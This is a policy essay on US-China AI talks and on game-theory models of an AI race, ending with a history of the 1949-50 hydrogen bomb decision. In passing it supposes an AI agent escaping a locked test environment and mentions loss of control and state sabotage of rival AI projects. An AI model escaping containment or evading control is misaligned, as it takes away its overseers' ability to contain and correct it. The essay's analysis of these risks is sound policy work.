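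Bessent's record from May suggests that his claim has some basis but may be overstated. He announced a protocol then, and within days Beijing confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue, which was less specific than what he had described. The same may be true of Shenzhen. Xi could have agreed with a general remark about people staying in charge of weapons, which his public position would allow, and Bessent could have described it as a rule. Beijing also publicly denied Trump's account of a private assurance from Xi on Taiwan, which is another reason to wait for a Chinese text.

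### Why the nuclear pledge was possible

Biden and Xi got further in Lima than anyone has since. Both governments published the same statement that people, not machines, must control nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander think this was possible because neither side gave anything up. Each government already held this view for its own reasons, and neither's decision depended on the other accepting the same constraint. On their account, the two sides negotiated only when and in what setting to announce it.

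The pledge to leave launch decisions to people needed no inspectors because neither side had much reason to break it. If Beijing secretly let a computer decide when to launch, it would gain little, and Washington would have no reason to do the same, since the American computer could still start a war by mistake. Leaders also have an obvious personal reason to keep that decision for themselves.

MacCarthy and Schonander offer no internal documents to support their account, and if the pledge required no sacrifice, China's earlier reluctance needs explaining. Asia Financial reports that Washington had pressed Beijing for months to drop its resistance to nuclear arms talks. China then had about 500 operational warheads, by the Pentagon's estimate, while the United States had 1,770 deployed. Beijing may have feared that any joint statement would draw it into negotiations about warhead numbers.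 That fear would support MacCarthy and Schonander's view that the announcement was the hard part, but it would also mean that the announcement carried a risk for China.

Each country's policy might also come to depend on the other's. A government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders before they can respond has a motive to automate retaliation. Faster and more accurate missiles on the other side strengthen that motive, so a new American weapon could change what China considers prudent, regardless of any pledge.

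A pledge works differently when it requires each side to give up something useful. Suppose both governments promised to stop their companies from training models above a certain level of hacking skill. Each would lose a tool that its spies and soldiers want, and each would gain most by secretly breaking the promise while the other kept it. Each would therefore find the promise worth keeping only if the other kept it too, and would want a way to check.

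Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants the dialogue to aim at agreements that would place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this treats the talks as arms control, which requires trust the two sides lack. They prefer what Sheehan calls "parallel" action, in which each government shows the other how it tests or contains models and then does whatever it finds sensible at home. MacCarthy and Schonander would rule out all trades, including better chips for China in return for limits on its open models.

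Neither government can be cheated when the two act in parallel, but parallel action yields only limits that each would choose anyway, and a limit on the race itself is hardly one of those. Governments can, however, change their minds about what is in their interest. If American testers showed Chinese colleagues how an agent had escaped from a locked environment, Beijing might require a similar test of its own companies because it does not want agents loose in China. Carnegie Endowment researchers recommend starting with tests for extreme risks, because the methods are still immature and mostly unstandardised in both countries. They suggest that the two sides compare how they organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Bessent's agenda for November also starts with tests for extreme risks.

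Whether the Shenzhen understanding resembles the Lima pledge depends on which of Bessent's versions one accepts. He insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition", which is believable for the order to begin a war, since no president wants to leave that to software, but much less so for decisions within a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces hope to use AI to decide faster than their enemies, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told American forces that moving too slowly is the greater risk. An army that waits for human approval of every shot gives up some of that speed. So if the presidents did agree on something, it was more likely the narrow version, about starting a war, which requires both to give up little.

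### A trap for China or a handicap for America

Sullivan attributes the failure in Geneva to suspicion. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". He believes Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were sincere in private about the need to cooperate. But he thinks they felt far less urgency than the Americans, expected a long process, and saw little connection between loss of control and how China was using AI. He says their urgency has since grown.

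The suspicion persisted in September 2026. State media and commentators, summarised by Asia Times, claimed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and they expected tighter American controls to follow. Their claim about Washington's motive is doubtful, since Trump was boasting of a lead of a year or more, but they were right about the controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. McGuire's proposal would also do little to reassure Beijing, because it combines safety talks with maximum pressure through export controls.

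According to the Los Angeles Times, American officials came to believe that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity deals of the Obama years had put American companies at a disadvantage. Some fear that Beijing will again present itself as the weaker party to win favorable terms. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as indifferent to the most advanced AI as it claims. He says that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair" and that some leaders of Chinese laboratories admit they may never catch up because they lack computing power. If he is right, Beijing has a strong motive to ask for limits that slow the United States. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that cooperation would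 probably lead to the theft of intellectual property.

These doubts are serious objections to a cap on capabilities but matter little for the Lima pledge, which Washington would want to keep even if Beijing broke it. They apply partly to the incident channel, because Blumenthal's concern covers the warnings American officials send, which could describe how an American model works. Although McGuire would like more from the talks, he said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

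## When does a rival's behaviour justify going without limits?

China's behaviour can justify going without limits only when the best American policy depends on what China does. If the danger from AI is small compared with the benefit of winning, racing is the best choice whether or not China races. If American precautions would make Americans much safer even while China raced, taking them is the best choice whatever China does. In the cases between these two, "they will not stop" is a relevant and sometimes decisive argument.

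Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes these conditions precise. Its models are far too simple to predict what Trump or Xi will do, but they are useful for finding missing premises in an argument.

### Three games

Suppose the United States and China each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome to the United States. The values for China are the same with the roles reversed.

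| Game | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmony game | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better by one point either way, so for an American official who believes that this is the game, the claim that China is racing adds nothing to the case for racing. When both countries race, each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Both would gain from an agreement that punished racing by more than one point, so China's attitude matters to an official considering such an agreement.

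In the assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, the United States would rather hold back together with China than race alone, and its worst outcome is holding back alone. Let p be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p to the United States, because it gets 4 if China also holds back and 0 if China races. Racing is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, because it gets 3 if China holds back and 1 if China races. Holding back is better when 4p > 1 + 2p, or when p is above one half, so information about what China will do can change the decision.

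In the harmony game, if China holds back, the United States gets 4 for holding back too and 1 for racing. If China races, the United States gets 2 for holding back and 0 for racing. Restraint is therefore the best choice for the United States whatever China does. The nuclear pledge that Biden and Xi made in Lima probably fits this game.

Only the order of the numbers determines which game it is. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) against putting much weight on anything else in tables like these. For instance, the threshold of one half depends on the sizes of the numbers, which I would have to invent for any real case.

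### Part of the dispute about China is a dispute about risk

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, explains that the kind of game the two countries are playing depends largely on how dangerous the technology is. In the post's model, the winner of the race gains a prize W if it keeps control of its AI, and the loser loses the same amount. With probability q, the winner loses control and both countries suffer a disaster of size D. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If neither builds the technology, both get 0.

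A country that races alone can then expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is more than the 0 from mutual restraint only if q is below W/(W + D). This threshold is a 10% chance of losing control if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance if it is 99 times as bad. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and an assurance game above it.

The same assumptions show how much trust restraint requires. If China races, holding back costs the United States (1 − q)W, because China then wins for certain instead of half the time. If China holds back, American restraint gains qD − (1 − q)W. Weighing the two by their probabilities, restraint is the better choice when p is greater than (1 − q)W/(qD). For a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, this gives:

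| Chance that the winner loses control | Confidence in China's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 5% | No level is enough |
| 12% | About 81% |
| 20% | About 44% |
| 50% | About 11% |

Two officials who both see an even chance that China would hold back can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one puts the risk of losing control at 12% and the other at 20%. They may sound as if they disagree about China when they actually disagree about the risk. If the danger is "a hoax", as Trump told the All-In audience, q is close to zero and no Chinese promise could make restraint worthwhile. Amodei has put the risk at 10% or more, according to the post, so for him the answer can depend on whether China would hold back.

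The value of winning matters just as much. One reader of the post objected that superintelligence might let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age, so that leader might think winning is worth a large gamble. The author replied that few government officials make decisions on that basis, though the heads of AI companies might.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American think tank RAND, presents a model centred on the value of winning. The country that comes first receives a payoff A and the other receives B. If either accelerates by neglecting precautions, both lose c. A cautious country facing an accelerating one comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a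 prisoner's dilemma if that gain is greater than c, and in an assurance game if it is smaller.

Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" implies that A, the value of coming first, is much larger than B, the value of coming second. Putin's remark in November that owning the newest models no longer guarantees superiority implies a smaller difference. If A is 10 and B is 2, a limit that cut the cautious country's chance of coming first from 50% to 25% would lower its expected payoff by 2 points, so mutual restraint would be stable only if the shared danger were worth more than 2. A rule that delayed its companies by a few weeks might cut the chance only to 48%, which would lower the payoff by 0.16. So the case against a long pause is much stronger than the case against a modest testing requirement, even for someone who agrees with Trump about the value of winning.

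Other formal work reaches similar conclusions. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models two companies under a common threat of disaster and finds that low risk sustains perpetual racing while high risk rules it out. This agreement is unsurprising, since any model in which racing endangers both sides will favour restraint once the danger is large enough. None of these results establishes how large the danger is.

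#### Does holding back alone make anyone safer?

Neither the LessWrong post nor the RAND report produces a harmony game under its main assumptions, except in the post's extreme case where the winner is certain to lose control. In the post, only the winner's AI can cause the disaster. In the RAND model, both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one accelerates. A country that holds back while its rival races therefore gives up its chance of winning without becoming any safer.

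*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have a rational motive to remove their own precautions if the leader's mistake would destroy everyone and coming second means losing sovereignty. In an ordinary research race, a company that waits can learn from its competitor's mistakes, but waiting protects nobody from a mistake that destroys everyone.

The argument works for a disaster that either side could cause alone and that would affect both equally, but not for many smaller dangers, such as the July break-ins, which better containment at OpenAI would have prevented. The United States faces something close to a harmony game over a rule requiring such containment. The LessWrong author also points out that harmony becomes possible over a wider range of risks if the loser's AI can cause a disaster too, because each additional racer then adds danger.

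### What a large lead allows

Trump has said both that the United States is at least a year ahead and that it must not slow down. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) suggests that the first claim weakens the case for the second.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner avoids disaster, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

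When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, is its lead over the next team, Δ, divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety level to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its chance of winning without a disaster. If a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, overtaking has an expected value of about s − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader avoids disaster, for an expected value of s(1 − e). The follower therefore does better by overtaking when s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e. The leader chooses Δ/e because a higher safety level would give the follower a reason to overtake and a lower one would add needless risk.

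| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

When enmity is 0.5, the lead is 0.2 and the leader's safety level is 0.4, overtaking and staying behind are each worth 0.2 to the follower, so it is indifferent between them. With a lead of 0.5 at the same enmity, the leader can take every precaution and still win. A politician who says his country is far ahead is therefore giving a reason for more precautions. To argue for fewer, he would have to show that the lead is small or that the follower would take extreme risks to close it.

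The lead in this model is measured relative to what a team could gain by cutting corners, rather than in months. At enmity 1, the leader can take every precaution without risking being overtaken only if its lead exceeds everything the follower could gain by dropping all its precautions. Estimates of the American lead range from about four months to two years, but nobody has measured how many months reckless development would save.

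All the teams in the paper are equally hostile, but the e in the formula comes from the follower's choice. How careful the United States can be without losing its lead would then depend on how much China fears an American victory, and only indirectly on how much Americans fear a Chinese one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tighter export controls widened the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised Chinese enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level would fall slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375. A wider lead, which Amodei wants, therefore doesn't automatically make the leader more cautious.

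Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities can increase the danger. With two teams at enmity 1 and capabilities drawn from between 0 and 0.5, their formulas give a 75% chance of disaster if no team knows any capabilities, including its own, and about 83% if everyone knows them all. Teams that know the race is close have more reason to skimp on safety. But Armstrong's group also notes that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. The two findings are compatible because Armstrong's teams choose only once, whereas companies that choose repeatedly need to see what a competitor is doing before they can respond.

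In a more recent model, a state that pauses while ahead risks being overtaken. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between a complete pause and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. It sorts their choices into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, each wants to pause if the other does. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it.

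Their formulas show that a state's willingness to pause depends heavily on the size of the lead. Suppose the winner takes everything and the better-placed state is very likely to win. Two equally capable states will each pause if the other does once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, but each will pause regardless of what the other does only once it is about 8.9 times as bad. If one state has a lead of 0.2, it will pause regardless at about 1.35 times, but the follower will join it only at about 3.6 times. Between those two values, the leader pauses and the follower takes advantage by continuing. Trump's worry about one-sided restraint is therefore sound in this range, at least when the restraint is a complete pause.

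Reducing what the winner gains makes a pause easier. If the advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the 1.6 falls to about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues also believe that governments increasingly see the danger, but much of their evidence comes from polls, open letters and summits in 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

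### What each appeal to China needs

The claim that China will not hold back is relevant in an assurance game, and it is decisive there if the probability of Chinese restraint is below the threshold. Anyone who uses this argument therefore has to accept that AI is dangerous enough to make mutual restraint better than racing alone, and also has to claim that China would race even under an agreement. China's present conduct cannot show that it would, because in an assurance game a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

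Whether Washington races depends on how likely China would be to build a superintelligence under an agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example. Suppose Washington thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one. It also thinks that if it held back, there would be a 20% chance that China would build one and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If Washington considers these outcomes equally bad, it will race, because 10% is less than 20%. But it would hold back if an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to 5%.

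The claim that China wants no limits either would be a good reason for having no agreement if both governments preferred a mutual race to mutual restraint, a situation called deadlock. In the LessWrong model, deadlock requires a very low risk of disaster and a prize for the winner that is larger than the loser's loss. A government that expects no limits to hold might also say it wants none. It is then in an assurance game, and better evidence of the other side's intentions could change its mind.

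A promise from China justifies relying on China only if it makes Chinese restraint likely enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise without penalties is useless, because an American who believed it would still have the same reason to race. In a harmony game, it is unnecessary. In the assurance game, it could help, but a government that secretly intended to race would make the same promise, because its payoff is 3 if the other side holds back and only 1 if both race. The promise therefore needs to be backed by something that would be damaging to fake, or by a way to detect a breach.

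### The case for racing, and the replies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the first mover would gain a decisive advantage. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him as writing that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind." He reasons that once both governments understand this, each will fear that the other is about to break out of any agreement and will want to do so first, so the agreement would be most fragile when the danger was greatest.

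Hunter Ash, another supporter of racing quoted in the post, argues that nuclear deterrence may be a poor model. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and still retaliate after an attack. With a superintelligence, he says, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival built one in secret and kept control of it. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%. The LessWrong author replies that this is true only if the harm from a disaster is no greater than the benefit of winning.

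Distrust of an authoritarian rival makes it worse to hold back alone. If China might use its victory to dominate democracies permanently, the assurance game's payoff of 0 for holding back alone is too high. Replacing it with −6 raises the threshold for restraint from one half to seven eighths, so Washington would need to be almost 90% sure that China would hold back. This is a serious argument against relying on a vague promise. But it doesn't turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States would still prefer to hold back if it were confident enough that China would too.

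A supporter of racing can also argue that a country negotiates better terms when it is ahead. On this view, which resembles part of Amodei's plan, China will accept limits only when it sees that it cannot win. This is a good reason to have a lead but a weaker reason to avoid all limits, since a country can test its models and still keep its lead. The argument also conflicts with the claim that whoever comes first gains a decisive advantage. If that claim is true, a country close to winning has little reason to stop and negotiate, and its rival has little reason to believe that it will.

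#### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against an American crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. For the sake of argument, they accept its supporters' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if these premises hold, racing would be extremely dangerous.

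One danger is war, because a weapon that would let the United States defeat any rival would also have to overcome that rival's nuclear deterrent. China would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps hoping to keep the conflict limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack. It might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The United States might keep the project secret, which they consider unlikely for something so large. Or China might think it could win the race, but then the race would be close and leave no time for caution. A large American lead is also dangerous, because China would have less to lose by attacking.

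This is a severe form of the security dilemma. Abraham and colleagues summarise the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that the dilemma is worst when a rival cannot tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. AI fits that description unusually well, because a model that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in Chinese software. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei has written of using AI for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials in Beijing who read this could reasonably worry. By contrast, a rule requiring American companies to test their models would not threaten anyone in China.

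The next danger is loss of control. If a superintelligence could defeat the world's armies, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a country could gain such a military advantage only through very fast progress, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and that this speed would leave little time to develop methods of control. Finally, such a system would give the few people who controlled it immense power at home, endangering the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

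They conclude that the race is an assurance game. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice whenever the chance that the rival also holds back exceeds one ninth, so they think even imperfect checks could be enough.

The argument about war is persuasive against anyone who believes in a decisive advantage, but the payoffs are harder to defend. Racing alone would be worth much more than 2 to a government confident that it could control its AI and avoid a war. A leader might not see the concentration of power at home as a drawback if he expected to hold that power. The argument does not apply to someone who thinks AI will strengthen countries gradually, as electricity did, but that person also gives up the main reason for a desperate race.

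#### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that states will not hold back voluntarily. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would ban, and that without verification each side would expect the other to cheat. But they reject a hands-off approach as "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy", and they think a project to dominate the world would provoke an attack.

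Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each superpower would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed likely to produce a monopoly of power or escape control. It might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail, then openly attack power and cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think such sabotage is already easy enough to deter a bid for dominance. To make deterrence more stable, they want governments to agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

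If the threat works, a country no longer benefits from racing alone, because its rival would destroy the project before it could win. The two countries are then no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither has to trust the other's promises. The proposal also undermines the claim that a lead would let the United States win outright, since China would not have to match an American project to stop it.

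Deterrence of this kind has its own dangers. A government has to recognise a forbidden project in time, and it could mistake a commercial data centre for one. The victim of a cyberattack on a power plant might not accept that it was a limited warning. Nuclear deterrence depends on an event that everybody would recognise, but it is unclear when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. OpenAI and Anthropic already use their models to help build the next ones, so a company could cross the line during routine research.

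### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat the race as one decision, but governments and companies make new decisions constantly. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version in which two countries repeatedly choose between caution and acceleration until one of them builds artificial general intelligence. Cooperation is easier if caution brings greater benefits in the meantime. Suppose accelerating alone would bring a net gain of 1 point at the finish. If the chance of reaching the finish is 10% in each round, caution needs an advantage of only about 0.11 points per round to keep both countries cautious. If the chance is 50%, it needs an advantage of a full point. Believing that the finish is near therefore weakens cooperation, and both enthusiasts and alarmed researchers have been encouraging that belief.

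People in a race also respond to more than their expected payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate rewards, but built up a risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, which attitudes to risk alone could not explain. If officials react similarly, constant talk of losing to China could make them less careful than their own estimates of the danger would justify. But each participant's risk affected only that participant, whereas an AI disaster could hit both sides, and volunteers are a poor guide to how governments with expert advisers would act.

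The United States and China are not single players. Roussel and colleagues point out that a president also competes in elections, which can favour choices that are bad for the country in the long run. Companies within each country also race one another, so a US president who was certain of China's restraint might still need domestic rules to slow the race between OpenAI and Anthropic. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the pressure to race into impatience, the harm a disaster does to others, and the contest for the prize. An agreement with China would ease the contest for the prize but would not remove the impatience.

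Other countries matter as well. A 2020 survey found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and people who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them. With many developers, the least cautious may determine the outcome. In the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues, where all capabilities are known, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from about 83% to 87.5%. But few of the 72 programmes could have afforded to build a frontier model, so the count overstates how many could compete.

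Some omissions favour restraint. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the second country to build advanced AI might do better than the first by learning from its mistakes. An accident caused by haste might also produce a public backlash that delays the leader. Other omissions favour speed, such as the possibility that one country would gain more from winning or suffer less from a disaster, which would give the two countries different incentives.

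Governments can also adopt policies that involve neither racing nor holding back. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster however fast the technology develops. The country would make the systems around AI more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's new military capabilities. Much of that work would be worth doing whether China raced, held back, or broke a promise to hold back.

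## What happened when earlier leaders relied on claims about a rival's restraint?

American leaders have both overestimated and underestimated the threat from their rivals. Around 1960 they feared a Soviet missile force many times larger than the real one. In the 1970s they signed a ban on biological weapons with Moscow, which then secretly expanded its programme. In 1949 the advocates of the hydrogen bomb guessed correctly that Stalin would not hold back, but that alone didn't show the United States had to hurry. Chinese hacking did fall around the time Xi Jinping promised in 2015 to stop stealing commercial secrets, but analysts still disagree about whether the promise caused the fall.

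### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

On 23 September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, by Herbert York, a physicist and former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, most American atomic scientists had predicted at the end of the war that this would take four or five years, and it took four years and six weeks. But many officials had forgotten the forecast or never heard it, and thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward. They wanted to respond to the test, and several scientists and politicians proposed building the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super".

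An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, such as uranium nuclei. The Super, or hydrogen bomb, would use an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of nuclei of deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and a designer could keep adding it until the bomb was too heavy to deliver. The explosion might be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Eight members of the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. They thought the bomb had a better than even chance of working within five years, but all eight opposed the all-out effort.

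They disagreed about whether the American decision should depend on the Soviet one. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted to give up the weapon unconditionally because it could become "a weapon of genocide". The six accepted that the Russians might build it anyway, but wrote that an American programme would not deter them. If the Russians used the weapon, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with the new weapon. On this reasoning, Soviet restraint was welcome but not a condition for American restraint, as in a harmony game.

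Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, the other two, found the weapon just as repugnant. But they suggested that Truman also invite other nations to join a solemn pledge not to build it. The pledge would need no inspectors, because the United States could probably detect a test from a distance. American scientists had just found and analysed the fallout from the first Soviet atomic bomb. A country that cheated would have to test because, as Fermi and Rabi's colleagues had explained, only an explosion would show whether a design worked.

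However, a test comes late in a weapons programme, so Soviet physicists could have done years of calculations in secret before a test revealed the breach to Washington. Fermi and Rabi thought the United States could accept that risk because it would still have its atomic bombs.

The five commissioners split three to two, and their chairman sent Truman the opposing recommendations on 9 November in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). Lilienthal and two others advised against building the bomb for the time being. One of the two, Henry Smyth, argued that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls on weapons of mass destruction, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean thought renouncing the bomb publicly would offer the Soviet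 Union a monopoly and have "no good effect on the Kremlin".

All five nevertheless agreed on the technical premises. The Russians knew the basic ideas and could probably build the bomb in about the same time as the Americans. The United States could expect to detect their first test. Until at least 1956, hydrogen bombs might not greatly increase the area that American forces could destroy, because the same effort could go into more atomic bombs. If that was right, coming second for a year or two would do much less harm than the word "monopoly" suggests.

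#### What the advocates claimed

In *The United States Military Position* (1949), the Joint Chiefs of Staff called sole Soviet possession of the bomb "intolerable" and said that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to Truman that catastrophe was all but certain if the Russians got the bomb first.

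The chiefs and the commissioners inferred what Moscow would do from what its scientists could do, and cited no direct evidence of a Soviet project. The inference was reasonable, but it took the place of an analysis of the bomb's military value, which officials could have made without knowing anything about Stalin. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes how the commission's staff tried for weeks to get the Pentagon to estimate that value. The first Pentagon draft mostly repeated the chiefs' general conclusions. In February 1950, two days after Truman's decision, the acting chairman of the commission asked whether the military had established a requirement for the bomb, and the Pentagon's representative said it had not.

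Truman made the decision on 31 January 1950 in a meeting of less than ten minutes. He told Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Lilienthal that the United States should never use such weapons, but that he had to make them because of the Russians' behaviour. When Lilienthal began to object, Truman gave a different reason. He said a quiet review would have been possible if a senator had not mentioned the bomb on television, but there was now so much excitement that he had to go ahead. That morning, Acheson had told his colleagues that pressure from Congress ruled out a delay.

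Stalin's conduct was therefore one of two reasons, and the other would have been just as strong if the claim about Stalin had been false. Truman did not first try Fermi and Rabi's pledge or Dean's secret approach. His public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) said only that the commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In early March, he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

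#### What Stalin was doing

Stalin's government had begun official work on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, more than a year before Oppenheimer's committee met. Goncharov reconstructs the history from Soviet documents in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*. A small group of theorists started studying fusion in 1946. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in Britain who spied for Moscow, handed over a detailed description of an American design. Stalin received a translation in April. On 10 June his ministers ordered the weapons laboratory to examine whether such a bomb was feasible, and gave a Moscow institute 48 hours to set up a supporting team. The team included Andrei Sakharov, who had devised his own promising design by the autumn.

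Soviet leaders read Fuchs's documents as evidence that the Americans might be close to major advances. According to York, American work on the Super had never had a high priority. Fuchs's papers also did not show that the main mass of fuel would burn. Each government took the other's interest in the hydrogen bomb as a reason to speed up. The Soviet government did so first, before the United States had decided to build one.

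But the Soviet programme also seems to have responded to American decisions. In June 1949 a conference at the weapons laboratory drew up recommendations for organising further work. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who supervised the project, made no new administrative decisions about them until 31 January 1950, the day of Truman's announcement. Goncharov notes the coincidence but does not claim that the announcement caused Beria's decisions. There are other explanations. Beria's scientists were busy with their first atomic bomb until the end of August, and the head of the laboratory had already ordered the recruitment of more theorists in December. The documents make it very likely that Stalin would have pursued the hydrogen bomb even without an American programme, but they do not show how hard he would have pushed.

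Sakharov, who later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of stupidity and weakness, and would have pushed on just as hard in both cases. He was a junior scientist in 1949 and did not hear Stalin's deliberations. But he knew the system from inside and had no wish to excuse the arms race, so his judgement is strong evidence that Stalin would not have followed an American example of restraint.

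It counts for much less against York, who assumed that the Russians would have ignored American restraint and asked what harm this would have done. The United States exploded its first true hydrogen bomb, of 10 megatons, on 1 November 1952. On 12 August 1953 the Russians tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, but it yielded only a few hundred kilotons. They did not explode a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) explains that the real interval was three years, and that people who cite a gap of barely ten months are comparing different weapons.

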